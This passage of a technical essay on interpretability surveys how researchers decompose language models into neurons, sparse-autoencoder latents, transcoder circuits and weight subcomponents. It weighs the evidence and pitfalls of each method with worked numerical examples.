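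A pole is one side of a neuron, either positive or negative. If 10 percent of poles don't have one main job, and each neuron uses both of its poles, then between 80 and 90 percent of neurons have one main job on each side. The figure is 80 percent if the poles without one main job all belong to different neurons, and 90 percent if each affected neuron has two of them. Even a neuron with one main job on each side might do two unrelated things, because the two jobs can differ.

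The estimate also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. The essay describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on other sea voyages and on other technology of the period, such as steam engines. Suppose its activation is above 5 on the Titanic, between 2 and 5 on other voyages, and between 1 and 2 on steam engines. It has one job with a cutoff of 5, but one, two or three with a cutoff of 1, depending on which of these topics the person counting groups together. Cammarata mentions the same problem with idioms that mean nearly the same thing in two languages. When only strong activations count, the essay's estimate of the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97 percent, based on relatively small samples.

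Some neurons appear to have extra jobs because of errors in the audit tool. The Titanic neuron, for example, often fires when the next word will be "boat", but the tool examined only the preceding text and so listed those firings as unrelated. Such errors make neurons seem to mix more unrelated jobs than they do, and generous labels have the opposite effect. Cammarata advises against treating the score as precise and says early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

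The rise from 1.7 percent to 90 percent therefore doesn't measure how much cleaner networks have become. The old figure came from an automated test of written explanations, while the new one came from an audit that used looser categories and different models.

### Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit

Tigges and colleagues avoid some of these judgments by examining what a neuron does in a circuit. For each extreme activation of the neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They then group activations with similar traces into "modes". Two activations on very different texts belong to the same mode if the same neurons were involved before and after.

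In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The exceptions usually had few modes. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for "Colorado" and a rare one for "tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and include case studies of how the rest of the model determines which meaning applies.

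This method doesn't require judging whether steam engines belong with ships, but it still requires a cutoff for how similar two traces must be. Clustering may also find a few tidy groups in almost any data. To check for this, one can draw a random direction in a layer's activation space and analyze it as though it were a neuron. If random directions had equally few modes, the tidiness would come from the method or the text rather than from the neuron axes. Tigges and colleagues ran a set of these baselines, but their abstract gives results only for neurons. The claim that neurons are natural units depends on how much neurons differ from random directions.

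### Testing a written description

If a neuron has a clear job, a short description of that job should predict when the neuron fires. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write such descriptions. Given a description, a separate judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

It is easy to tell a neuron's passages apart from random text. To recognize the passages for a Colorado neuron, a judge needs little more than the topic, and would do well even if the neuron really responded to all mountain states. Accuracy of 95 percent is also less informative when a neuron rarely fires strongly. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5 percent of those passages and 5 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 on which the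 neuron fires strongly and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2 percent of the flags would be correct.

In a harder test, the judge simulated the neuron's activation token by token. The experimenters ablated the neuron and measured how much of the resulting increase in loss the simulated activations could undo. The simulation undid 73 percent of the most that this procedure could undo. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 nats and 0.008 of that was repairable, the simulation would repair about 0.006. This shows that the descriptions capture a good deal of what the model gets from the neuron, and it is much stronger evidence than recognizing a topic.

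The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They probably couldn't do this using descriptions based on coincidences in the corpus. But the test can succeed for a neuron's main job even if the neuron has another job that nobody has noticed.

Descriptions of ordinary neurons aren't always so accurate. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 neurons from the texts that activated them most, then use each description to predict which of 20 new texts activated the neuron, as half of them did. In a model trained to keep few neurons active, the average accuracy was 0.866, 43 percent higher than in an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary model's accuracy was therefore about 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

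Several differences could explain the gap between 61 and 95 percent. GPT-4o-mini is much worse at describing neurons than agents that can run experiments, and the two tests studied different models. The active texts in the *Sparse Transformer* test also included some weaker activations, chosen in proportion to their strength. The two results would agree if neurons were easy to describe at their strongest activations and harder to describe at weaker ones.

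### Below the strongest firings

Tigges and colleagues report that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. Their simulation result applies only to strong firings, and by their definition a neuron is in its extreme range on only about 6 percent of tokens.

Removing most of the weak activations raised this model's loss by only 2.9 percent. This is a good reason to start with the strong ones, but it doesn't show that the weak ones have the same job. Some neurons in the toy networks seemed to respond to a single feature when strongly active, but also had small weights for other features. If many of a model's neurons are like this, a rare behavior could depend on weak activations in many neurons whose labels are unrelated to it.

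A neuron can also activate strongly but have little influence, because other neurons in its layer can cancel its output (*RACE*, 2026). Suppose one neuron adds the vector (3, 0.2) to the residual stream and another adds (−3, 0.2). Their sum is (0, 0.4), so the first neuron's large output contributes only 0.2 to the result. A label based on its strongest activations would describe the part that cancels. *RACE* therefore scores a neuron by how consistently its output points in the same direction as the layer's total output. Tigges and colleagues trace which later neurons respond, which also offers some protection against this kind of mislabeling.

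### Reading a neuron by what it writes

A neuron that fires on two unrelated texts adds the same vector both times, apart from its size and sign. In their November 2026 work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap therefore asked whether that vector carries one concept or several. Examining the vector can reveal a connection that isn't visible in the triggering texts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John, because the name is in the neuron's output and not in the text that triggers it.

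The second sum in a SwiGLU neuron can be negative while the gate is open. This neuron's activations are always negative when its gate is open, so it adds its output vector with the sign reversed. A researcher who read the output vector without checking the sign of the activations would get the neuron's effect backward.

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, to turn output vectors into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages Jacobians from many positions in text into one matrix for each layer. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by that matrix gives the words the neuron makes more likely.

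Shone and Dunlap used this tool, and switched neurons off to test what they had read, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the sampled cases. This doesn't show that 99 percent of neurons have one job, because a neuron may add "John" in one context and, with its sign reversed, something unrelated in another, without ever adding both at once. But mixing harms circuits most when a neuron does add both at once, because the unwanted concept enters the residual stream and other neurons have to ignore or cancel it.

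The 8-billion-parameter Granite model needs about 170,000 neurons per token. If the 1 percent rate held for all of them, about 1,700 would be adding something unrelated. How much that matters depends on how large their unrelated contributions are.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the lens's average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters and works mostly by discarding the clusters that give poor readings. Noise could hide a second concept in an output vector or make a false one appear. A neuron might also write something that no word expresses, such as a signal that a quotation is still open, and the lens could miss it because it is made for finding words. The ablations partly check for both problems.

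Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This addresses an old concern that each layer has its own code. If the direction for "John" is nearly the same in layers 10 and 28, a researcher can follow it through a circuit without translating between layers.

Their work on facts distinguishes between recall that is spread across many neurons and recall that is unreadable. A model recalls a fact through many neurons, but their contributions are generally related to the fact, so a person could read each one. The difficulty is that there are many contributions to read, and changing one path leaves the others working.

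The labels are also useful. In a companion paper, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors hidden by finetuning. These results would be very unlikely if the labels were mostly wrong, but none of these tasks requires a label to cover everything a neuron does.

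### Unusual inputs

A sample of ordinary text can easily miss a neuron's rare jobs. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, a neuron's activation is above its 97th percentile on 300 million of them. If the neuron has a second job that comes up once in a billion tokens, only ten of those strong firings belong to that job. A sample of 1,000 strong firings has about a 0.003 percent chance of including any of the ten, so the neuron would almost certainly appear to have only one job.

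This matters because people want interpretability partly to anticipate behavior that nobody has seen yet. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this objection to the Goodfire results and lists texts on which to repeat the tests, including nonsense, system prompts, jailbreaks, "glitch" tokens that make models misbehave, and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does.

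Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. Their approach is less vulnerable to this problem because a neuron's output vector is fixed in the weights, so it is the same on a jailbreak as on a news article. The dataset can still affect when the neuron fires, in which direction, and what later layers do with the result.

### When the unit is a group

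Neurons that each do only one job might still be the wrong parts for a circuit diagram if the model uses them only in groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups without specifying their functions in advance, then tests whether each group is necessary and sufficient for the model's predictions.

One group had six neurons across six layers. Removing all of those layers' MLP computation except these six neurons and four that are always on barely changed the prediction. The median KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, was 0.053. If that is in nats, the tokens the original model predicted lost about 5 percent of their probability on average. This is very sparse, although the other layers kept all their neurons. The search left many prompts unexplained. It may have missed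 the groups responsible, or the model may have used too many neurons for any small group to be enough.

Cammarata also leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The same news report quotes several skeptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

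Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Labels for 90 percent of the neurons still wouldn't show how the neurons work together.

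## Sparse dictionaries and the dense activity they leave unexplained

Researchers who doubt that neurons are the right parts to decompose a network into usually look for better ones by training a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. These tools represent each input with few active units only because their training penalizes or forbids using many, so the sparsity of the result does not show that the network itself is sparse. Researchers can learn more by examining what the tools leave out and testing whether the units predict the effects of changing the network.

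### How the method imposes sparsity

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector *x* into a longer vector *a* and then rebuilds *x* from it:

*a* = σ(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc), *x*′ = *W*_dec *a* + *b*_dec.

Each entry of *a* is a latent, a name that keeps these learned units apart from whatever features the network itself represents. Each column of *W*_dec is one latent's direction, the set of directions is the dictionary, and the two *b* vectors are learned offsets. Training minimizes

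|*x* − *x*′|² + *S*(*a*),

where *S* is a penalty on active latents. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two common versions. In a TopK autoencoder, σ keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, σ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and *S* is a constant λ times the number of active latents.

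A TopK autoencoder with *k* = 50 has an L0 of 50 on any data, including random noise. A penalty of λ per active latent can also produce a low L0 when many features are present. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of 10 perpendicular features of strength 1 and 1,000 of strength 0.1, so each group contributes 10 to its squared length. Using a latent for a strong feature reduces the squared error by 1, and using one for a weak feature reduces it by 0.01. If λ is 0.04, using a latent lowers the total loss only for the strong features. The autoencoder then has an L0 of 10, although the vector contains 1,010 features and the reconstruction omits half of the vector's squared length.

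A low L0 is therefore evidence of sparsity in the network only if the reconstruction is also good.

### Choosing how many latents may be active

Most papers treat L0 as a free choice and prefer whichever method has the smallest error at a given L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this can favor the wrong dictionary.

Suppose feature A appears alone on half of all inputs and together with feature B on the other half. Both features have strength 1, their directions are perpendicular, and the autoencoder can use only one latent at a time. With one latent for A and one for B, it misses a feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.5. With one latent for A and another for "A and B together", its error is zero. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore favors the second dictionary, although one of its latents mixes two features.

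Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders on artificial data with five perpendicular features, two of them active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another from the correct dictionary but with an L0 of only 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were active, their latents picked up a negative amount of it.

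In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an autoencoder with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Setting L0 too low affected every latent. Setting it too high also produced mixed latents, but many others stayed correct.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the overlap between latents, since latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, the average overlap was smallest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, which was also roughly where the latents were best at detecting labeled concepts. The method is better at ruling out low values than at finding the right one, because one of the Gemma curves is nearly flat above 200. There may also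 be no single right value, since at an L0 of 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed.

Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The Llama Scope autoencoders have an L0 of 50, and Arora and colleagues used them when they found neurons to be about as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents. If the right L0 for that model is near 200, they compared neurons with latents that mixed features.

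An L0 of 200 would also be high for Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions. The formula for random directions gives noise of about 0.29 in each reading when 200 features of equal strength are active. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, the size used in this experiment, about 1,500 absent features would then look present. Either the model's feature directions interfere much less than random ones would, or the 200 latents do not represent 200 separate features.

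### Errors that larger dictionaries do not remove

Earlier experiments had found that the error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow. This suggests that the error doesn't consist only of features that the dictionary had no room for, since a larger dictionary would capture those. Engels and colleagues therefore studied the error vector, *x* − *x*′, in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

If the dictionary lacks a feature with direction *v* and strength *s*, the error contains *sv*. A dot product with *x* gives the strength, so this part of the error is a linear function of *x*. Engels and colleagues fitted the best linear map from *x* to the error on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The map predicted 15 to 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. They called the rest nonlinear error.

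In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error but about as much nonlinear error. The nonlinear error did shrink when L0 was higher, meaning that more dictionary entries were used at once. One would expect this if some of the activity is dense. But many of these autoencoders had an L0 of about 60, so part of the error may instead come from the mixing that a low L0 causes.

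The encoder could also be choosing the wrong latents from a good dictionary. To check this, Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. The total error fell by 3 to 5 percent, and its nonlinear part hardly changed.

New autoencoders trained on each part of the error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59 percent for the nonlinear error. This gap is small, so the two parts may differ less in kind than their names suggest. Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to that part's size. Both parts therefore affect how well the model performs.

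### Latents that are active much of the time

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens even though training favors sparse ones. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Researchers had suspected that such latents were a side effect of training.

Sun and colleagues tested whether training tends to produce dense latents from any data. They removed from the model's activations all the directions that an autoencoder's dense latents covered, then trained a new autoencoder on what remained. Very few dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense ones appeared as before. The dense latents therefore come from particular directions in the residual stream.

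Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent a variable that takes both positive and negative values. If each latent is active on 45 percent of tokens, the pair represents one variable that is active on 90 percent. The density of single latents therefore understates how dense the underlying variables are.

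Dense latents make up a larger share of the active latents than of the dictionary. The paper's percentages imply that a late-layer dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 120 dense ones, or less than 1 percent. Each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so on average at least 12 of them are active per token.

Many of the dense features have recognizable functions. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which helps the model predict a period or a line break and is relevant at almost every token. Others raise the scores of all tokens that begin with a certain letter. One pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the pair's direction changed that uncertainty. This effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the step that rescales the residual stream, so the model probably uses this direction to adjust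 its confidence through the rescaling.

Another group of latents is harder to reconcile with a fixed dictionary. One pair of opposite latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model toward one latent of a pair and used a judge model to classify which of the two topics the continuation matched. When the judge was given examples of the topics from the same text, it rated 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear for the most responsive pairs. With examples from other texts, it rated 53 to 80 percent unclear. These latents may point to the current topic, so that their meaning depends on the text. They could also represent a general property that nobody has identified. In either case, a label based on one text would be wrong for another.

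These dense variables don't rule out circuit analysis. Researchers could treat a few dozen always-present variables as a fixed part of every circuit diagram, much as Arora and colleagues set aside the neurons that were active everywhere. The nonlinear error is a bigger problem because it has no labels.

### Building a circuit for one prompt

An autoencoder only describes a vector at one point in the network, so transcoders, which imitate a whole MLP layer, are better suited to tracing circuits. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as sparse and faithful as autoencoders in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended them to connect latents across layers. Each latent in their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder's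 version of the output at layer *ℓ* is

*y*′_ℓ = Σ *W*_(*k*→*ℓ*) *a*_*k*, summed over all layers *k* ≤ *ℓ*,

where *a*_*k* contains the latents that read from layer *k*.

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP layer with the transcoder's imitation and add back the difference between the true and imitated outputs. They also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values on this prompt. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original, and the effect of one latent on the input of another is now linear. Each latent's input is therefore a sum of contributions from known sources. If latent *s* has activation *a*_*s* and its total weight to latent *t* is *w*, it contributes *a*_*s* × *w* to *t*'s input. For example, a "Texas" latent with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the input of a "say Austin" latent. If other sources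 contribute 1, the total input is 3.

An attribution graph shows these contributions as links between the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the possible next tokens. It also has error nodes, which represent the differences added back at each layer and token. An error node can influence later latents, but it has no incoming links and no interpretation, so any path traced back to one stops there.

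Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the latents and links with the most influence on the output, then group similar latents by hand. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" latents and activated "California" latents from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

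### How much the graphs capture

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which 235 were active per token on average, and its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. A transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token and an error of 11.5 percent. Without error correction, the smaller model running on its transcoder predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues measured this only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text.

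Errors compound along a path. In one example graph, built with a cross-layer transcoder, about 80 percent of the input to the important nodes came from latents or tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. But only 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the two figures were 78 and 37 percent. Path length would be expected to produce about this difference, since two steps at 80 percent leave 64 percent and four steps at 78 percent leave 37 percent. In another example, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Much of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage may therefore come from shorter paths.

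Sometimes the errors hide the whole explanation. When Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model recognized the request.

The graphs are also built with the attention patterns held fixed, so for a multiple-choice question they leave out how the model found the right option. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later extended the graphs to show how attention patterns form.

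Restricting the graph to active latents can also leave out causes. Ameisen and colleagues found that latents for familiar names suppress "can't answer" latents. Explaining why a model invents an answer may require knowing why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, but the graph omits inactive latents by default. There are tens of millions of them, so it is hard to know which to add.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the published diagrams show only a small part of the model's computation.

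### Sparse data or a sparse algorithm

A sparse, accurate dictionary can still describe the data better than it describes the algorithm. The variables that are best for computing often combine freely, with many in use at once. For example, researchers have found that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes only two coordinates, both usually nonzero. Adding three days could then be a single rotation that works from any starting day. A sparse autoencoder could instead give each day its own latent, with only one active at a time. This description has a lower L0, but it replaces the rotation with a table of 49 entries, one for each pair of a starting day and a number of days to add. The table would be correct but would not show the rotation.

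The strongest answer to this argument is that a language model has many tasks but works on only a few at once. The circle of days is needed only when the text concerns days, so its two coordinates are sparse across texts even though they are dense within the task. A dictionary of limited size also has to cover every other task, so it has too few latents to give each combination of values its own. This suggests that the natural parts are small groups of variables, with few groups active at once and all the variables in a group active together. Circuit analysis could work with such groups, but current dictionaries are not designed to find them.

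Large dictionaries tend to break general concepts into specific cases. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. Each "say during" latent covered only some contexts, and the latents became more specific as the transcoder grew. The researchers address this by grouping latents by hand, but the unit in the diagram is then a group that a person chose.

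*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that pressure for sparsity can make a transcoder learn a mechanism that the network doesn't have. The network computes the absolute value of each input, using two ReLU neurons per input. A transcoder trained on ordinary sparse data recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then changed the data so that 5 percent of it consisted of copies of one point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The network has three active neurons on this point, but the transcoder learned a single latent that detects the whole point and outputs all three values. Its other latents for those three inputs changed so that they were inactive on the repeated point, which left one active unit instead of three.

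The transcoder's outputs remain nearly right on the training data but can be wrong elsewhere. Suppose the latent for the first input becomes ReLU(*x*₁ − ½*x*₂ − ½*x*₃). It is correct when only the first input is present, and it gives 0 at the repeated point. But if the first two inputs are 1 and the third is 0, it gives 0.5 when it should give 1. The transcoder also misrepresents which inputs affect which outputs. At the repeated point, raising the second input changes only the second output in the real network, but changes all three in the transcoder. Olah found that training the transcoder to match these responses as well as the outputs mostly removed the false latent. The false latent appeared only with both the repeated data and the sparsity penalty, so the penalty was partly responsible.

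Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a network that computes a known logical function in several steps. The transcoder can replace these steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same answers. This bias makes the two-step path from Dallas to Austin somewhat more convincing, since the method tends to omit intermediate steps rather than invent them.

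A test on a real model also found differences from a known circuit. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier researchers had found neurons that favor years above whichever year the prompt gives. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found cross-layer transcoder latents that also favor large numbers. But the most influential latent favored years after about 12 almost regardless of the starting year, and another was active only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. The neurons appear to make a general comparison, while the second latent covers only some starting years. Goodfire chose the latents from a single prompt, which may explain why they suited starting years near 11. Still, someone who saw only these latents could easily conclude that the model uses a collection of special cases.

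### What interventions can show

Sparse latents predict many effects of changing the network, which they could not do if they described only the data. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later latents. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.72.

Some of this agreement is nearly guaranteed, because direct links are linear and the experiments keep attention fixed. Indirect effects are a better test. One layer after a change, the transcoder predicted the direction of the real model's movement fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The researchers also often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original values to change the output. If the latents contained the whole mechanism, setting them to zero should have been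 enough.

The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is more persuasive because the model's answer itself changes. It shows that the model uses some representation of the state, but not that "Texas" and "California" are separate units. For example, if a model stored days of the week as points on a circle, replacing a "Monday" latent with a "Thursday" latent would also move the point to the right place and give the right answer. A better test would use a point halfway between two days, where a rotation would still work but a lookup table would have no entry.

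### One direction, several effects

These methods all assume that a direction keeps its meaning when its strength changes and when another direction is added to it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found counterexamples to both assumptions in common language models.

The experiments use steering vectors, which a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behavior. In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector to have four different effects at four different strengths. For example, it might make the response negative in tone at one strength and produce another of the effects, without the negative tone, at a different strength. In the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered toward their own task but whose sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

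These vectors are artificial, since training was set up to find them. A steering vector has thousands of adjustable numbers, so it isn't very surprising that one can meet four requirements at once. Hewitt replies that vectors from autoencoders, or from differences between average activations, are no more natural, and that trained vectors usually steer better. That is a fair objection to excluding the examples, but it doesn't show how often the directions models use in ordinary text behave this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear.

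The result weakens the common argument that if adding a direction produces a behavior, the direction must represent the corresponding concept. It matters most for experiments that push latents far outside their normal range, as those on attribution graphs often do. A latent's effect at minus five times its usual activation may poorly predict its effect at its usual activation. Keeping latents within their normal range avoids this problem, but the effects are then often too small to change the model's answer.

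## Splitting the weights into subnetworks that are rarely active

Autoencoders and transcoders describe a network's activations, but it is the weights that do the computing. A group of researchers now at the interpretability company Goodfire has therefore tried to split up the weights directly. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and write it as a sum of components of the same length:

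θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

A network's weights can be split into components that add up to the original weights. For example, a network with only two weights, 3 and 1, could be split into (2, 2) and (1, −1). On any one input, removing all but a few components should leave the network's output unchanged. In principle, this split could reveal rarely active subnetworks even where the neurons are often active.

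### Choosing components by their gradients

Braun and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. It turns their three conditions for a useful decomposition (faithful, minimal and simple) into three terms of a loss, each with its own weight:

|θ − ΣP_c|² + *D*(*f*_θ(*x*), *f*_κ(*x*)) + Σλ^*p*.

The first term makes the components add up to the original weights. In the second, κ is the sum of the *k* components that matter most for the input *x*, and *D* measures how much the network's output changes when it uses only those weights. The third term keeps the active components simple. It adds up their singular values λ, each raised to the power *p*. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, and because *p* is below 1, the term favors matrices that act along few directions.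 With *p* = ½, one singular value of 2 adds about 1.4 to the sum, while two singular values of 1 add 2.

APD chooses the *k* components by running the network once and computing the gradient of its outputs with respect to the weights. It uses this gradient to estimate how much each component contributes, then runs the network again with only the top *k*.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, listed the faults of this method, which they had helped develop. Each component is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components take a thousand times as much memory as the network. The researcher has to know in advance how many components an input needs, and the method works only within a narrow range of settings. The penalty on singular values also makes the components too small, since shrinking a singular value lowers the penalty.

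The gradients can also be misleading. Suppose a component sets some value inside the network to 10, but the output stops changing once that value exceeds 1. A slight change to the component has no effect, so its gradient is zero, but removing the component changes the output substantially.

### Random ablations instead of estimates

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, replaces the large components with much smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

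*W* ≈ *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + *U*_C*V*_Cᵀ.

A rank-one matrix projects its input onto one direction, *V*, and outputs a multiple of one output direction, *U*. Each rank-one piece of a 768 by 3,072 matrix can be stored as 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues call the pieces subcomponents, because one mechanism may need several of them, perhaps in different layers. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

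SPD also needs no fixed *k*. Small extra networks learn to predict each subcomponent's causal importance *g* on each input, a number between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength from 0 to 1. Training rewards outputs that stay close to the original under these masks and penalizes high importance values, so a subcomponent should be important only if the output suffers without it.

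The random strengths make this test stricter than switching off everything unimportant at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would count as unimportant if the test always removed them together. A random mask often leaves one stronger than the other, which changes the score, so SPD has to count both as important.

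Random masks also rule out a decomposition that memorizes the data by using a separate component for every input, plus one more to make the components sum to the original weights. The masks would leave thousands of components meant for other inputs partly on, and the output would be wrong.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey had tried a different approach in April 2025, in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. For each input, they compute a loss that compares the network's output with a baseline output, then take its gradient with respect to the weights. They look for low-rank directions in weight space that let them write each input's gradient as a weighted sum of only a few directions, such as 3*P*₂ + 0.5*P*₇. If *P*₂ appeared only in the gradients for French text, it would be a candidate for a French subnetwork. But gradients describe only the effects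 of very small changes, so this method has the same weakness as APD's estimates. In the example with the value of 10, the essential component would not appear in the gradient.

### A network with five known subnetworks

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on the toy model of superposition, which stored five features in two dimensions as a pentagon. Its matrix *W* has two rows and five columns, one for each feature. If only the third feature is present, *Wx* is a multiple of the third column, and the other four columns contribute nothing. The true subnetworks are therefore five rank-one matrices, each with one column of *W* and zeros elsewhere.

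Splitting *W* into its two rows would also give components that add up exactly to *W*, and fewer of them, but almost every input would need both. SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them matched the columns of *W*, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The five had the correct directions to three decimal places and the correct lengths to within about 1 percent, whereas APD's components for this model were about 10 percent too short.

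A variant of this network tests whether the method finds sparsity that isn't there. It has an extra two-by-two identity matrix in the middle, which leaves its input unchanged. Every feature passes through this matrix, so the right answer is a single dense component. A transcoder could appear sparser by giving each of the five features its own latent, but components that add up to the actual weights can't do this. A component for one feature would have to output zero for the directions of the other four, and any two of those directions span the whole plane, so the component would be zero. SPD found the dense component, as two subcomponents that add up to the identity matrix, but APD did not.

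APD and SPD also gave different results for the network that handles 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 parts, but SPD found 50 subcomponents there that were active together on every input, which makes them one dense component. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because *k* was poorly chosen. If so, a method of this kind can produce a sparse structure that isn't in the network, even when the network is this small.

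SPD produced the same error when its penalty was too strong, splitting the output matrix into roughly one part per function. The importance values fell well below 1, and the reconstruction got worse. When the penalty was too weak, a single function activated many subcomponents of the input matrix. The results also depended on the random seed in networks that spread the same task over two or three layers.

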